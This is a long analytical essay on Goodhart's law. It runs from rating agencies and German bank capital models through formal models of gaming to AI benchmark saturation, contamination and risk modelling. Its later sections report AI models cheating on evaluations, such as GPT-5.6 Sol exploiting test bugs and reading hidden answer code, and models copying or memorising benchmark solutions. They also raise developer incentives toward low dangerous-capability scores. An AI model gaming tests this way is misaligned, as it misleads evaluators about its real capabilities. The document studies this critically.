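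The worst failures came in CDOs built from the lower tranches of mortgage securities. As Diamond and Rajan explain, issuers pooled these tranches and cut the pool into new ones, producing more AAA bonds. In a slump like the one in the worked example, the lower tranches of every boom-town pool would be wiped out at once, so combining them would hardly spread the risk. By July 2009, agencies had downgraded 79% of the AAA tranches of the asset-backed CDOs in Griffin and Tang's sample, which held mostly mortgage securities. The figure for corporate-loan CDOs was 30% and still rising.

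Issuers could run the agencies' software for both kinds of CDO, so access to the model cannot explain this difference. Better data may partly explain it, since Standard & Poor's had records of corporate defaults and rating changes going back to 1981. Issuers probably also gain more from exploiting a model built on thin data, because its errors are larger.

It is hard to tell from ratings alone whether inaccuracies came from errors in the model or from issuers exploiting it, because nearly every tranche had an issuer who wanted a high rating. A better test would compare two estimates of the same borrower's risk, only one of which affected anyone's costs.

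### Banks that set their own capital requirements

Germany introduced new bank rules in 2007, which made such a comparison possible. Banks have to fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. The Basel accords are international standards for how much capital banks need. Under Basel I, regulators sorted loans into broad categories with a flat requirement for each, so choosing safer borrowers within a category didn't reduce the capital a bank needed.

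Basel II let a bank use its own models to estimate each borrower's chance of defaulting within a year. The lower the estimate, the less capital the bank needed. Supervisors had to approve the models, but many banks had more than 100 of them, with thousands of parameters. In Germany, only the largest banks adopted this approach, because the systems were expensive.

In *The limits of model-based regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) used the German central bank's records of individual loans to compare these estimates with actual defaults up to 2012. The estimates for loans under the new rules were too low. In an earlier version of the study, Behn and colleagues put the average error at 0.5 to 1 percentage points, which is large relative to the median estimate of 0.38%. If the banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for these loans, an increase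 of 76%.

The financial crisis could have caused an error like this without misconduct. But supervisors approved the models one loan portfolio at a time, so for several years the same bank had some loans under the new rules and others under the old ones. It estimated the chance of default for both, but only the estimates under the new rules affected its capital requirements. The estimates for loans under the old rules did not show the same bias.

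Behn and colleagues also compared default estimates for firms that borrowed from two of these banks, one of which had moved the loan to the new rules while the other had not. Both banks were estimating the firm's chance of default in the next year, but the estimates that affected capital requirements were 22% to 29% lower, which reduced those requirements by 12.5% to 17.5%. The other bank's estimate works as an audit measure, as NAEP does for state tests. An unexpected recession can't explain the difference, because both banks were lending to the same firm in the same year.

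A lack of data is also an unlikely explanation. Supervisors often delayed approval until a bank had collected more data on a portfolio, so the loans already under the new rules should have had more reliable estimates.

The errors were largest where banks had most to gain. Banks that were short of capital reported lower estimates than other banks, even for the same firm in the same year. So did banks with a large share of their business in lending. The estimates were also furthest below actual default rates for firms that looked safe. Under the Basel formula, cutting an estimate by a tenth of a percentage point saves more capital on a safe borrower than on a risky one. There is no obvious reason for honest modelling errors to vary with a bank's need for capital.

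The banks seem to have known more about the risk than their estimates implied, judging by the interest rates they charged. Loans under the new rules carried higher rates on average than those under the old rules, although the banks reported lower risk for them, and the rates seemed to predict defaults better than the estimates did. This evidence is less direct, because the records did not contain interest rates and Behn and colleagues had to work them out from firms' income statements. Banks can also charge more for reasons other than the risk of default. When Behn and colleagues compared loans to the same firm, rates under the new rules were similar or higher, although banks that believed their lower estimates should have been willing to charge less.

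For loans made in the year after the reform, the banks' estimates fell short of actual default rates by about 0.8 percentage points more in 2009, and 1 point more in 2010, than for loans made in the year before it. The banks do not seem to have simply marked down their existing estimates, since a loan's estimate did not change significantly when it moved from the old rules to the new ones.

Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law and suggest that the reform made the models less accurate by changing banks' incentives. Loan officers may have stopped recording doubts about a borrower that would have raised the estimate, much as mortgage lenders stopped collecting soft information. Banks may also have lent more to firms whose risk their models underestimated, as the issuer in the worked example did with boom-town loans. In either case, the estimates could become too low without anyone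 entering a false number. The data cannot show how many of the errors were deliberate.

### Daníelsson's corollary

In 2002, before Basel II took effect, the economist Jón Daníelsson proposed a corollary to Goodhart's law, that a risk model breaks down when regulators use it. The German evidence supports the weaker claim that using banks' risk estimates to set capital made those estimates too low. Other explanations are hard to support because the study compares two banks lending to the same firm. An estimate 22% to 29% below its benchmark still contains information, and the study does not show that the banks' models stopped distinguishing safe firms from risky ones. However, capital requirements depend on the level of the estimates, so the missing €34.7 billion was a serious failure of the rule even if the models still ranked borrowers well.

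Daníelsson's corollary fits the rating agencies less well. Regulators relied on their ratings too, and by 2008 at least 44 US Securities and Exchange Commission rules and forms referred to them. But in Griffin and Tang's data, the model was more accurate than the agency's final ratings. Some of the damage came from people overriding the model, which a better model would not have prevented.

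## Formal models of how much information survives targeting

A targeted indicator can keep some of its information, as the German banks' estimates did. Economists and computer scientists have modeled how much survives once people respond to the indicator's use, and how much the user can recover by re-estimating the mapping from the indicator to the outcome it predicts. A 1976 argument by the economist Robert Lucas explains why that mapping might need re-estimating.

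### The Lucas critique

In the 1970s, governments compared policies using large statistical models of the economy. Economists estimated a model's coefficients from past data and then simulated a different policy. Lucas objected that the coefficients described decisions people had made while they expected the old policy to continue. When the policy changes, people decide differently, and the coefficients change too. A model could therefore forecast the next few quarters well and still be useless for choosing between policies.

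Uneasy Money's *The Lucas Critique Revisited* (2013) lists the three cases Lucas worked through: consumer spending, tax credits for investment, and the Phillips curve, which is the tendency for unemployment to be low when inflation is high. A government that relied on the curve might accept permanently higher inflation to reduce unemployment. The economists Edmund Phelps and Milton Friedman argued that this would fail because workers and firms would come to expect the inflation and build it into wages and prices, and average unemployment would end up where it started.

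The Lucas critique doesn't depend on anyone gaming an indicator, so it fits Britain's M3 equations after 1971 better than any account based on manipulation. But it doesn't provide a way to estimate how much an equation's coefficients will change when policy changes. Some may hardly move, and the critique alone isn't enough to identify them.

### Quality and the ability to game

*Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) presents a more specific model of what determines how much information is lost. People in the model differ in their "natural action", which is the score they would get if nothing depended on it, and in their gaming ability, which is how easily they can raise the score. An observer sees only the final score and can't tell which of the two produced it.

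When the stakes rise, everyone games more, but people with high gaming ability raise their scores the most. Differences between scores then reflect gaming ability more and the natural action less. If everyone had the same gaming ability, all scores would rise by the same amount, as when every candidate gained 1 point from coaching.

The model also implies that one user of a score can make it less informative for another. If landlords began to choose tenants by credit score, people would have more reason to work on their scores, and lenders might learn less from the scores.

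### How gaming responds to the weight

The coached candidates in the earlier example gained a fixed amount from coaching. In Frankel and Kartik's model, the amount of gaming depends on how much weight the user gives the score. The numbers below are invented.

People's quality has mean 0 and variance 1, and without gaming the score would equal quality exactly. The user predicts

predicted quality = b × (score − average score),

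where b is the weight. Everyone wants a high prediction. Adding g points to the score raises a person's prediction by b × g and costs that person g²/(2m), where m is their gaming ability. The next point is worth b and costs g/m, so people stop when g = mb. Ability averages 2, has variance 2 and is unrelated to quality.

At weight b, the variance of scores is 1 + 2b², of which quality contributes 1. The best-fitting weight is therefore 1/(1 + 2b²), which is also the share of the variation in scores that reflects quality. The mean squared error of the predictions is

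error = (1 − b)² + 2b⁴.

The (1 − b)² term arises because a low weight understates real differences in quality, and the 2b⁴ term is the error that gaming adds to the predictions.

Before anyone gamed the indicator, the right weight was 1 and the error was 0. The table shows what happens if the user starts with that weight and re-estimates it each time people have responded.

| Weight in use | Share of score variation due to quality | Error |
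|---|---|---|
| 1 (the old rule) | 33% | 2.00 |
| 0.33 (first refit) | 82% | 0.47 |
| 0.82 (second refit) | 43% | 0.93 |
| 0.43 (third refit) | 73% | 0.39 |
| 0.73 (fourth refit) | 48% | 0.65 |
| 0.59 (where refits settle) | 59% | 0.41 |
| 0.50 (chosen in advance) | 67% | 0.375 |

Someone who ignored the scores and predicted the average for everybody would have an error of 1, so the old rule is now worse than not using the scores at all. The scores are still informative, because a third of their variation comes from quality.

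Refitting overshoots at first. The user finds heavy gaming in the scores and cuts the weight to 0.33. People then have little reason to game, so the next data show little gaming and the user raises the weight to 0.82, which brings the gaming back. The swings get smaller, and the weight settles near 0.59, where the rule is the best fit to the data it produces.

### The case for a weight that is too low

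If the user instead commits to a weight of 0.5, the error falls to 0.375, so the rule that best fits the data is not the most accurate one. Frankel and Kartik (2019) prove in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* that, in their model, the most accurate weight is always lower than the one where refitting settles.

A weight of 0.59 fits the data best, so lowering it slightly barely worsens the fit. The lower weight also reduces gaming, which makes the scores more informative, and near 0.59 this benefit is much larger than the loss of fit. As the weight falls further, the user wastes more good information, and at 0.5 that loss matches the benefit.

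Holding the weight at 0.5 takes discipline, because once people have responded to it, a weight of 0.67 will fit the data better. Switching to 0.67 would cut the error to 0.33 until people noticed. They would then game more, and the error would rise to 0.51.

A user in a competitive market may be unable to resist giving an indicator its full weight. Frankel and Kartik point out that a bank that deliberately underused credit data would lose out to rivals that used it fully. Each bank has little effect on how much borrowers game the data, so it would bear the cost of underweighting and get almost none of the benefit. The two suggest that a government might step in, but that a large search engine or online shop could lower the weight by itself.

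The gain in the example is modest, about 9% of the error. When quality and gaming ability are unrelated, the best weight is never less than about 79% of the weight at which repeated refits settle. The gain can be much larger if the best gamers tend to have the lowest quality. Frankel and Kartik suggest this is plausible for online sellers, since those who pay for fake reviews may also cut corners on their products.

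Most real scores combine several facts, some easier to game than others. *Scoring Strategic Agents* (2019) gives the example of credit utilisation, the share of a card's limit that someone has used. A consumer can lower it by spreading the same spending over more cards, without becoming less likely to default. The length of a credit history is harder to change. Frankel and Kartik therefore suggest that credit scores should give more weight to the length of the history, and less to utilisation, than a statistical fit would.

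### When refitting settles

Refitting converged in the example, but it doesn't always. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies whether it converges for predictions in general. The paper calls a prediction performative when acting on it changes the data, and a model stable when refitting it to the data it has produced returns the same model.

Their main theorem says that repeated refitting converges to a single stable model if

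ε < γ/β.

Here ε measures how far the data move when the model's parameters change by one unit. The loss is the measure of prediction error that the user minimises, and γ describes how sharply it curves around its minimum. If it curves sharply, a small change in the data can't move the best parameters far. β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change when the data or the parameters change. Refitting therefore converges when people respond weakly enough to the model. Perdomo and colleagues show that it can fail to converge if ε is too large or the loss lacks one of these properties.

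In an extreme case they describe, the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least a half, and 1 whenever it is lower. A traffic forecast could work like this if drivers avoided any road forecast to be jammed. Each time the model is refitted, its prediction switches between 0 and 1, and no stable model exists.

In the gaming example, repeated refitting settles on a stable weight only if the variance of gaming ability is less than four times the variance of quality. If it is eight times as large, the weight ends up alternating between about 0.85 and 0.15, with errors of 4.3 and 0.7. The user would do better on average by ignoring the scores.

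Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, show that refitting on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one converges for a wider class of problems. In the gaming example, if the user always pools the last two rounds and measures each score from its own round's average, the weight settles near 0.42 even when the variance of ability is eight times that of quality. Pooling stops the swings, but the weight still ends up where it fits best, which is higher than the most accurate weight.

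### Anticipating the response

Someone who knows how people will respond can skip the rounds of refitting. Hennessy and Goodhart recommend starting with unmanipulated data, simulating how people would respond to each candidate rule, and choosing the rule that performs best after that response. In the gaming example, this would give 0.5.

They also found an unexpected connection with Ridge regression, a standard method that shrinks a model's slopes to stop it from fitting noise. If everyone has the same gaming ability m and a prediction uses several facts, people add m times the slope to each fact. Each change raises their prediction by m times the slope squared, so the total increase is m times the sum of the squared slopes. Ridge regression penalises this sum, so it limits gaming as well as noise. Lasso, which penalises the absolute size of the slopes, is the right choice in the limit where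 the cost of changing a fact rises extremely steeply. Neither method works properly if the cost depends on the percentage by which people change a figure.

In most of Hennessy and Goodhart's analysis, manipulation destroys no information once the statistician allows for it, so their results are more optimistic than Frankel and Kartik's. Which model is closer to a real case depends mainly on how much people differ in their ability to game the indicator.

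### Four variants and four precedents

These models all concern people who respond to a rule. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) covers a wider range of failures.

- **Regressional:** this is the regression to the mean described earlier. Only a perfect measure avoids it.
- **Extremal:** selection leads to values outside the range where anyone had observed the relation. For example, an instrument may read too low once the wind is stronger than it was designed for.
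- **Causal:** the regulator's own action breaks the relation. Someone who chooses a site for its wind and then fills it with windmills will slow the wind down.
- **Adversarial:** someone with different goals causes the failure, possibly through one of the other three mechanisms.

The table applies these variants to the four precedents.

| What happened | Closest variant | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Central banks chose the measure of money that had looked most stable | Regressional | Good, but explains only part of the later failure |
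| British authorities sold extra debt to hold £M3 down | Causal | Good |
| Banks moved lending into bills to avoid the corset | Adversarial | Good |
| The M3 equations failed after the 1971 reform | Causal | Partial, because nobody was pushing M3 towards a public target |
| Teachers concentrated on tested topics | Adversarial | Good |
| Lenders stopped collecting soft information | Adversarial | Poor |
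| Rating models failed in a national housing slump | Extremal | Partial, because the slump would have happened whichever loans issuers chose |
| German banks' estimates fell once they affected capital | Adversarial | Good, although the method is unknown |

Mortgage credit scores fit the formal models worst. In the adversarial cases that Manheim and Garrabrant describe, someone manipulates the measure or uses it to select cases. Most mortgage lenders didn't manipulate the score but did less of their own checking of borrowers. Frankel and Kartik's model doesn't cover this behavior either, because people in it can game a score but can't cut back on effort that the score never recorded.

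The rating agencies also did damage that the four headings don't cover, by giving deals more AAA than their own model justified. The headings also don't cover drift, such as the changes in the economy that disrupted Kiefer and Mayock's default models.

Manheim and Garrabrant say that the variants often occur together and don't match what Goodhart, Campbell or Lucas originally meant. It can also be hard to tell from data which variant is causing a failure. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of a model that rates written answers. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so the model may learn to reward length. Selecting for a high rating then produces longer answers that are no better. This failure is causal, but in that study's experiments it would look much like the regressional kind. The distinction matters because a statistical correction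 for luck would still leave the model rewarding length.

### What the models assume

The case for underweighting depends on the user knowing roughly how much people differ in their ability to game. Suppose the user commits to a weight of 0.5, believing that the variance of ability is 2. If the variance is really 8, the error is 0.75, compared with 0.58 at the weight where pooled refits settle. If it is really 0.5, the error is 0.28, compared with 0.23 from refitting. A user who badly misjudges the variance in either direction would have done better to refit. Hennessy and Goodhart's method has the same weakness, since it requires knowing the cost of manipulation.

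Even refitting requires data on true quality from each round, which a user may not have. A mortgage lender, for example, has to wait years to see who defaults. A small sample may also misrepresent how people have responded, so *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation* (2026) refits against the worst case among all distributions close to the observed one.

People's abilities also have to stay the same. Perdomo and colleagues assume that using the same model at different times produces the same data. British banks' ability to avoid the corset changed almost overnight when exchange controls ended, so a correction estimated a month earlier would have been out of date. Such changes can also help, for example if good coaching became equally available to everyone.

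The example also assumed that gaming ability was unrelated to quality. If their correlation were −0.9, higher scores would predict lower quality under the old weight of 1, so even the ranking would fail. If gaming ability were very unevenly spread, the highest scores would come mostly from a few expert gamers, as with the leaked exam paper. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* calls Goodhart's law "strong" when pushing the measure too far harms the goal, and "weak" when doing so is merely useless.

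The assumption that conflicts most with the precedents is that the outcome stays fixed. Perdomo and colleagues tested refitting in a simulation based on real credit records. Applicants could change facts such as their number of credit lines, but the researchers assumed that these changes did not affect who defaulted. In reality, a high predicted risk leads to a high interest rate, which can push a borrower into default.

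The argument for underweighting can reverse when a prediction helps to bring about its own outcome. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin whose bias shifts towards whatever the model predicts. If the best slope is 0.2 without feedback, and each unit of slope in the model adds 0.1 to the true slope, repeatedly refitting the model leads to a slope of about 0.22. But the most accurate slope is 0.25, because a more extreme prediction makes the coin easier to predict. Similarly, a lender that cared only about accuracy might exaggerate the differences between borrowers, since the interest rates it charged would help its forecasts come true. Accuracy is therefore a poor goal for the lender, and even more so for its customers.

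Gaming can also reveal something useful, since the effort that raises a test score may come from a capacity for hard work, which matters at university too. Frankel and Kartik allow for this by making the outcome a weighted average of quality and gaming ability. With the stakes in the worked example, underweighting the score helps only if gaming ability makes up less than about 38% of that average. At that threshold, the mixture in the settled score matches the mixture in the outcome, so no correction is needed. Above it, the user should give the score more weight than refitting suggests.

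*Stakes and Signals* (Reyes, Riehl and Xu, 2024) found evidence of this in Brazil. The ENEM, a national exam, began as a measure of school quality, so pupils had little reason to care about their results. Between 2009 and 2017, selective federal universities adopted it for admissions, at different times in different states. Reyes and colleagues studied final-year pupils who were likely to take the exam whether or not universities used it for admissions, and compared states as their universities switched.

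The gap in scores between private and state schools grew by about 10%, as one would expect if richer families bought more preparation. Yet scores became better at predicting who would stay at university and graduate, with correlations about 10% to 30% higher. Prediction also improved among students on the same courses, so higher scorers getting into better universities was not the only reason. Private pupils had improved on a wide range of skills, especially those that best predicted success at university.

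Some of the improvement may have come from effort, since fewer pupils score low for lack of trying when the stakes are higher. The Brazilian result also concerns how well scores distinguish one pupil from another. It doesn't show whether average scores rose more than average learning, which was the main problem with American state tests.

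## How AI benchmark scores become harm estimates, and what optimisation does to them

Reyes and colleagues could check Brazilian exam scores against university records, but nobody has comparable records for harm done with AI. Most of the harms that worry researchers haven't happened, and when a criminal succeeds, it is hard to tell how much a particular model helped. Researchers who map benchmark scores to harm therefore start from experts' judgement instead of a statistical fit.

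### The SaferAI pilot

Murray and colleagues carried out their pilot study for SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, and published it in March 2025. In its scenario, a criminal group attacks a large American company. The group sends carefully tailored emails to get into the company's systems, installs malware, and then steals data or money or demands a ransom. The scenario has six parts:

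1. the number of groups that would try this kind of attack
2. the number of attempts each group makes in a year
3. the chance that the emails get the group into the company's systems
4. the chance that it creates and installs working malware
5. the chance that it then achieves its aims, such as stealing data
6. the damage from a successful attack.

Multiplying the six gives the expected damage in a year. The pilot covered only the fourth.

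Cybench has 40 tasks from hacking competitions, in which players break into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. Each task's first solve time is how long the fastest human team took to solve it. The researchers chose five tasks related to malware, with first solve times from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each one, experts estimated the criminals' chance of creating working malware if that was the hardest task their AI model could solve, assuming they could get past the model's safeguards. Professional forecasters provided the starting figure, a 25% chance without a model.

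Seven experts completed the exercise, and the researchers excluded two who had misread the question. The table shows the final estimates of the other five, who had discussed the tasks in two groups. The last column is the simple average of the five published figures.

| Hardest task the model can solve | First solve time | Group A (three experts) | Group B (two experts) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
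| It Has Begun | 7 minutes | 28% | 25.5% | 27% |
| Network Tools | 42 minutes | 35–45% | 27–28% | 36% |
| Unbreakable | 2 hours 3 minutes | 32–45% | 30% | 35% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 4 hours 4 minutes | 55–60% | 33% | 48% |
| Frog WAF | 5 hours 30 minutes | 70–75% | 38% | 58% |

The best models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, could reliably solve most tasks with a first solve time of up to about half an hour. The study estimated a 30–35% chance of success with such a model and a 40–65% chance with one that had saturated Cybench.

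Nobody gave an estimate near the middle of that second range for the hardest task, so the average of 58% describes neither group's view. Group A argued that many criminal groups have limited technical skill, so a model that could solve Frog WAF would help them a great deal. Group B replied that competition tasks are isolated puzzles, while someone writing real malware has to handle many connected problems. One member of Group B wrote that the discussion had persuaded them to focus less on a task's difficulty and more on whether it resembled a real network.

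The estimates also did not rise between the second and third tasks, although the third took the fastest team about three times as long. One expert thought Unbreakable was tedious rather than difficult. The format also had problems. The experts had only 15 minutes for each task, and some felt pushed to raise their estimates each time because the tasks came in order of difficulty.

Murray and colleagues use the term "inference gap" for the distance between a test result and what it means in the real world. This gap would exist even if no developer tried to raise its Cybench score. The money-demand equations fitted past data before they failed, but nobody has compared the pilot's mapping with actual attacks. That mapping may have been wrong from the start, for reasons unrelated to targeting.

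### From one step to a whole attack

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, which SaferAI published in December 2025, covers all six parts of a scenario. It uses the term "key risk indicator" for a measurement that informs any of them. Incident reports and uplift trials, which compare people's performance with and without AI, could also serve as indicators, but benchmarks are cheaper and allow comparisons between many models. Experts give a best guess and a plausible range for each number at several levels of benchmark performance. A computer then repeatedly draws values from these ranges to produce a distribution of yearly damage.

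Once the mapping exists, anyone can convert a new model's score into a harm estimate without consulting the experts again. This saves a lot of work, since a single scenario can take experts up to a month of part-time effort. But the mapping stays fixed while developers change how they train their models, just as mortgage default models stayed fixed while lenders changed how they checked borrowers.

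The rules for choosing a benchmark add to the danger. The best models must score well below the maximum, the tasks must be relevant to the harm, and the research community must accept the benchmark as meaningful. One sign of acceptance is a place on influential leaderboards, where developers gain most from a high score.

The methodology also assumes that a model which can solve a hard task can solve all the easier ones, and it encourages experts to infer broader skills from the hardest task solved. This is reasonable if the model solved that task through skill. But suppose a model can solve nothing harder than Unbreakable but has memorised a solution to Frog WAF. On the pilot's averages, its estimate should be 35%, but someone who looked only at the hardest solved task would use 58%. A single leaked solution can therefore distort this estimate more than it would distort an average over all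 40 tasks.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the methodology to nine kinds of cyberattack, using Cybench and a second benchmark, BountyBench. Human experts estimated the effect of AI in one of the nine scenarios, and language models simulating experts supplied the other estimates. In seven scenarios, the AI systems of the time increased the expected harm, and systems that saturated both benchmarks increased it further. As the tasks got harder, the human experts disagreed more, and the simulated experts' estimates fell further below theirs. The mapping from benchmark scores to harm is therefore least certain for the most capable models. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions.

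### Cybench runs out of hard tasks

Models soon reached the top of the Cybench scale. In the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (the report published with the model), Anthropic gave average scores of 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 79% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 93% for the new model, and called the benchmark saturated. Two months later, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had solved all 35 tested tasks in each of ten attempts, and that Cybench was "no longer sufficiently informative". The company also found that it had previously marked some correct answers as wrong, so a little of the apparent progress may come from better marking.

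By the methodology's rules, Cybench stopped being a suitable indicator about two months after SaferAI published its nine models. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a warning from Stanford's AI Index that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months". If experts need a month for each scenario, a benchmark can become obsolete soon after they finish.

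The pilot's mapping now gives every leading model roughly the same estimate, 40–65%, although their abilities differ a great deal. In tests on bugs in the Firefox browser, Opus 4.6 produced a working attack only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so reliably, in a setting without some of the browser's usual defences. Yet they were only 7 percentage points apart on Cybench. A mapping that ends at Cybench's hardest tasks is likely to miss most of the extra risk from the stronger model.

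Something similar may have happened to white pupils near the top of the Texas state test. This kind of failure does not require cheating, since a model can reach the top of a scale through skill alone. In September 2026, Anthropic reported results for Claude Mythos 5.1 on several newer tests, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym. These tests restore some room for scores to rise, but a new benchmark needs a new mapping from scores to harm before it can support an estimate.

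### Leaked answers and faulty marking

The clearest evidence of distorted scores comes from coding benchmarks. They matter for estimating harm because malware is software, and because safety decisions already depend on them. OpenAI uses coding scores in its Preparedness Framework, which determines the safeguards a model needs. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, adopted one such benchmark partly to "ground AI safety discussions", according to its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

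SWE-bench tasks come from real changes to open-source software. A model is given a description of a problem and must change the code to fix it, and hidden tests check whether the change works. In 2024 OpenAI asked engineers to check the tasks and published the 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified. The best score later rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported two problems with the benchmark.

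The first was contamination, meaning that models had been trained on the tasks or their solutions. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. One task's hidden tests required a setting called "edit_only", which the description did not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning identified the version of the software that had introduced the setting. OpenAI then had another model question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description.

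The second problem was faulty marking. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that an earlier model had often failed and found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%), or about 16% of the whole benchmark. In most of the faulty tasks, the hidden tests rejected correct solutions because the tests required a particular function name or checked for features that the task description left out. If no model could pass the faulty tasks without inside knowledge, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%, slightly above the best score at the time.

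Contamination raises scores and faulty marking lowers them, but the two errors don't simply cancel out. When a test requires a detail that the problem description omits, a skilled model may fail while one that has memorised the original fix passes. Rankings of models can therefore be wrong too. OpenAI found that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen in training.

The closest precedent for contamination is Texarkana, where contractors taught pupils the answers to questions on the final test. The contractors did it on purpose, but an AI developer can contaminate a model by accident, since many developers train on the same public code that the tasks come from. In that respect, contamination is more like the commercial tests in the Lake Wobegon reports, where school districts used the same questions for years. OpenAI found by questioning the models that they had been trained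 on some of the answers, but this method can't measure how many percentage points that added to each score.

### The replacement benchmark

OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, in the same article. Within eight months, the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation. Its automated review had identified 200 broken tasks, and its human reviewers 249.

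A score of 80.3% means passing about 587 tasks. Only 482 to 531 tasks were sound, so even a model that solved all of them must also have passed between 56 and 105 broken ones. Some broken tasks are easy to pass because their tests accept incomplete work, but the two reviews found about 30 and 69 of these, too few to account for all the passes. The rest probably came from other broken tasks, where a model might have inferred the missing details from nearby code or memorised the solution.

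According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings. It had found that some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes instead of solving the tasks.

Broken tasks can account for at most 34 points of the 57-percentage-point rise, even if the later model passed all 249 of them and the earlier model passed none. At least 23 points therefore came from sound tasks, though some of those could still reflect copying or contamination.

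The pattern resembles the sawtooth in American state tests, where scores fell when states introduced a new test and then climbed quickly. In both cases, people who saw only the climb could not tell how much of it reflected learning. But states usually kept a test for several years, while OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro for about five months.

### One model, three time horizons

A model can also exploit flaws in a test while taking it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden methods to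 improve a result. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | none given |

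METR normally counts cheating as failure. That may underestimate the model's skill, because a model that takes a shortcut might have been able to do the task properly. Counting cheating as success assumes that it could have. Discarding the attempts avoids both assumptions, but left METR without data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the lowest estimate is about the same as for Claude Opus 4.6, while the highest is nearly seven working weeks.

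METR considers none of the three figures robust. It still concluded from the long-term trend and other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. Those scores may have similar problems, so they are a weaker check than a measure nobody had reason to inflate. OpenAI also had the right to review the evaluation before publication, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

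This case resembles the Atlanta and Chicago schools where teachers changed pupils' answers, except that the model found the shortcuts itself and could do so without OpenAI intending it. METR could read a record of what the model had done, while the Chicago researchers had to infer cheating from odd patterns in the scores. If METR missed any cheating, even the 11.3-hour figure is too high.

Counting these attempts as failures can also be misleading when benchmark scores are used to estimate harm. A model that finds the answer in a hidden file hasn't shown that it can write software, but breaking into places where it isn't supposed to look can be evidence of hacking ability, which a criminal would value.

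### How much of the improvement is real

There is still good evidence that recent progress is real. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview found security flaws in widely used kinds of software and often turned them into working attacks. The model can't have memorised these flaws, because nobody had discovered them before. Anthropic is describing its own product, but outside testers also found large gains. Britain's AI Security Institute estimates the length of hacking task that a model can complete with 80% reliability. By February 2026, it estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, compared with about eight months in its earlier estimate. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted, according to The Decoder, although they had also reached the end of the institute's scale.

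The gains in American schools under No Child Left Behind were a similar mixture of inflation and real improvement.

Later results also provide evidence for both sides of the disagreement in SaferAI's pilot. Mythos Preview, which had saturated Cybench, completed a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert more than ten hours. This supports Group A's view that a model able to solve the hardest puzzles would be a serious help to criminals. But no earlier leading model had completed the simulation, even though Opus 4.6 had scored 93% on Cybench. A model could evidently solve nearly all the puzzles and still fail to complete the attack, as Group B had argued.

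Even the harder simulations leave out much of what stops real attacks, including active defenders. Mythos Preview failed a simulation of an industrial control system. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends that testers add defenders who respond to an attack. If real companies detect and stop most intrusions, harm estimates based on undefended systems will be too high, even if every score measures skill accurately.

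Mortgage lenders lost information when they stopped checking borrowers, whereas the hacking tests were missing information from the start because they never included defenders.

### When a developer prefers a low score

Developers want high scores on general benchmarks because they help attract customers and investors. A high score on a test for dangerous capabilities, however, can mean paying for more safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in the GPT-5.6 family as having "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, and describes the safeguards that OpenAI added as a result. A developer that wanted to avoid the expense of such safeguards would have a reason to prefer a lower score.

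Anthropic's card for Opus 4.6 shows how a low score can count as evidence of safety. The company used several tests to rule out that the model could automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. In one, the threshold was half of 45 hard SWE-bench problems, or 22.5, and Opus 4.6 solved 21.24 on average. If only three of the 45 problems had tests that no correct solution could pass, the model would have solved more than half of the rest. Such faults understate a model's skill, which makes it look safer in this test. OpenAI's audit suggests that they are common among the SWE-bench problems that models often fail, although it did not examine Anthropic's selection.

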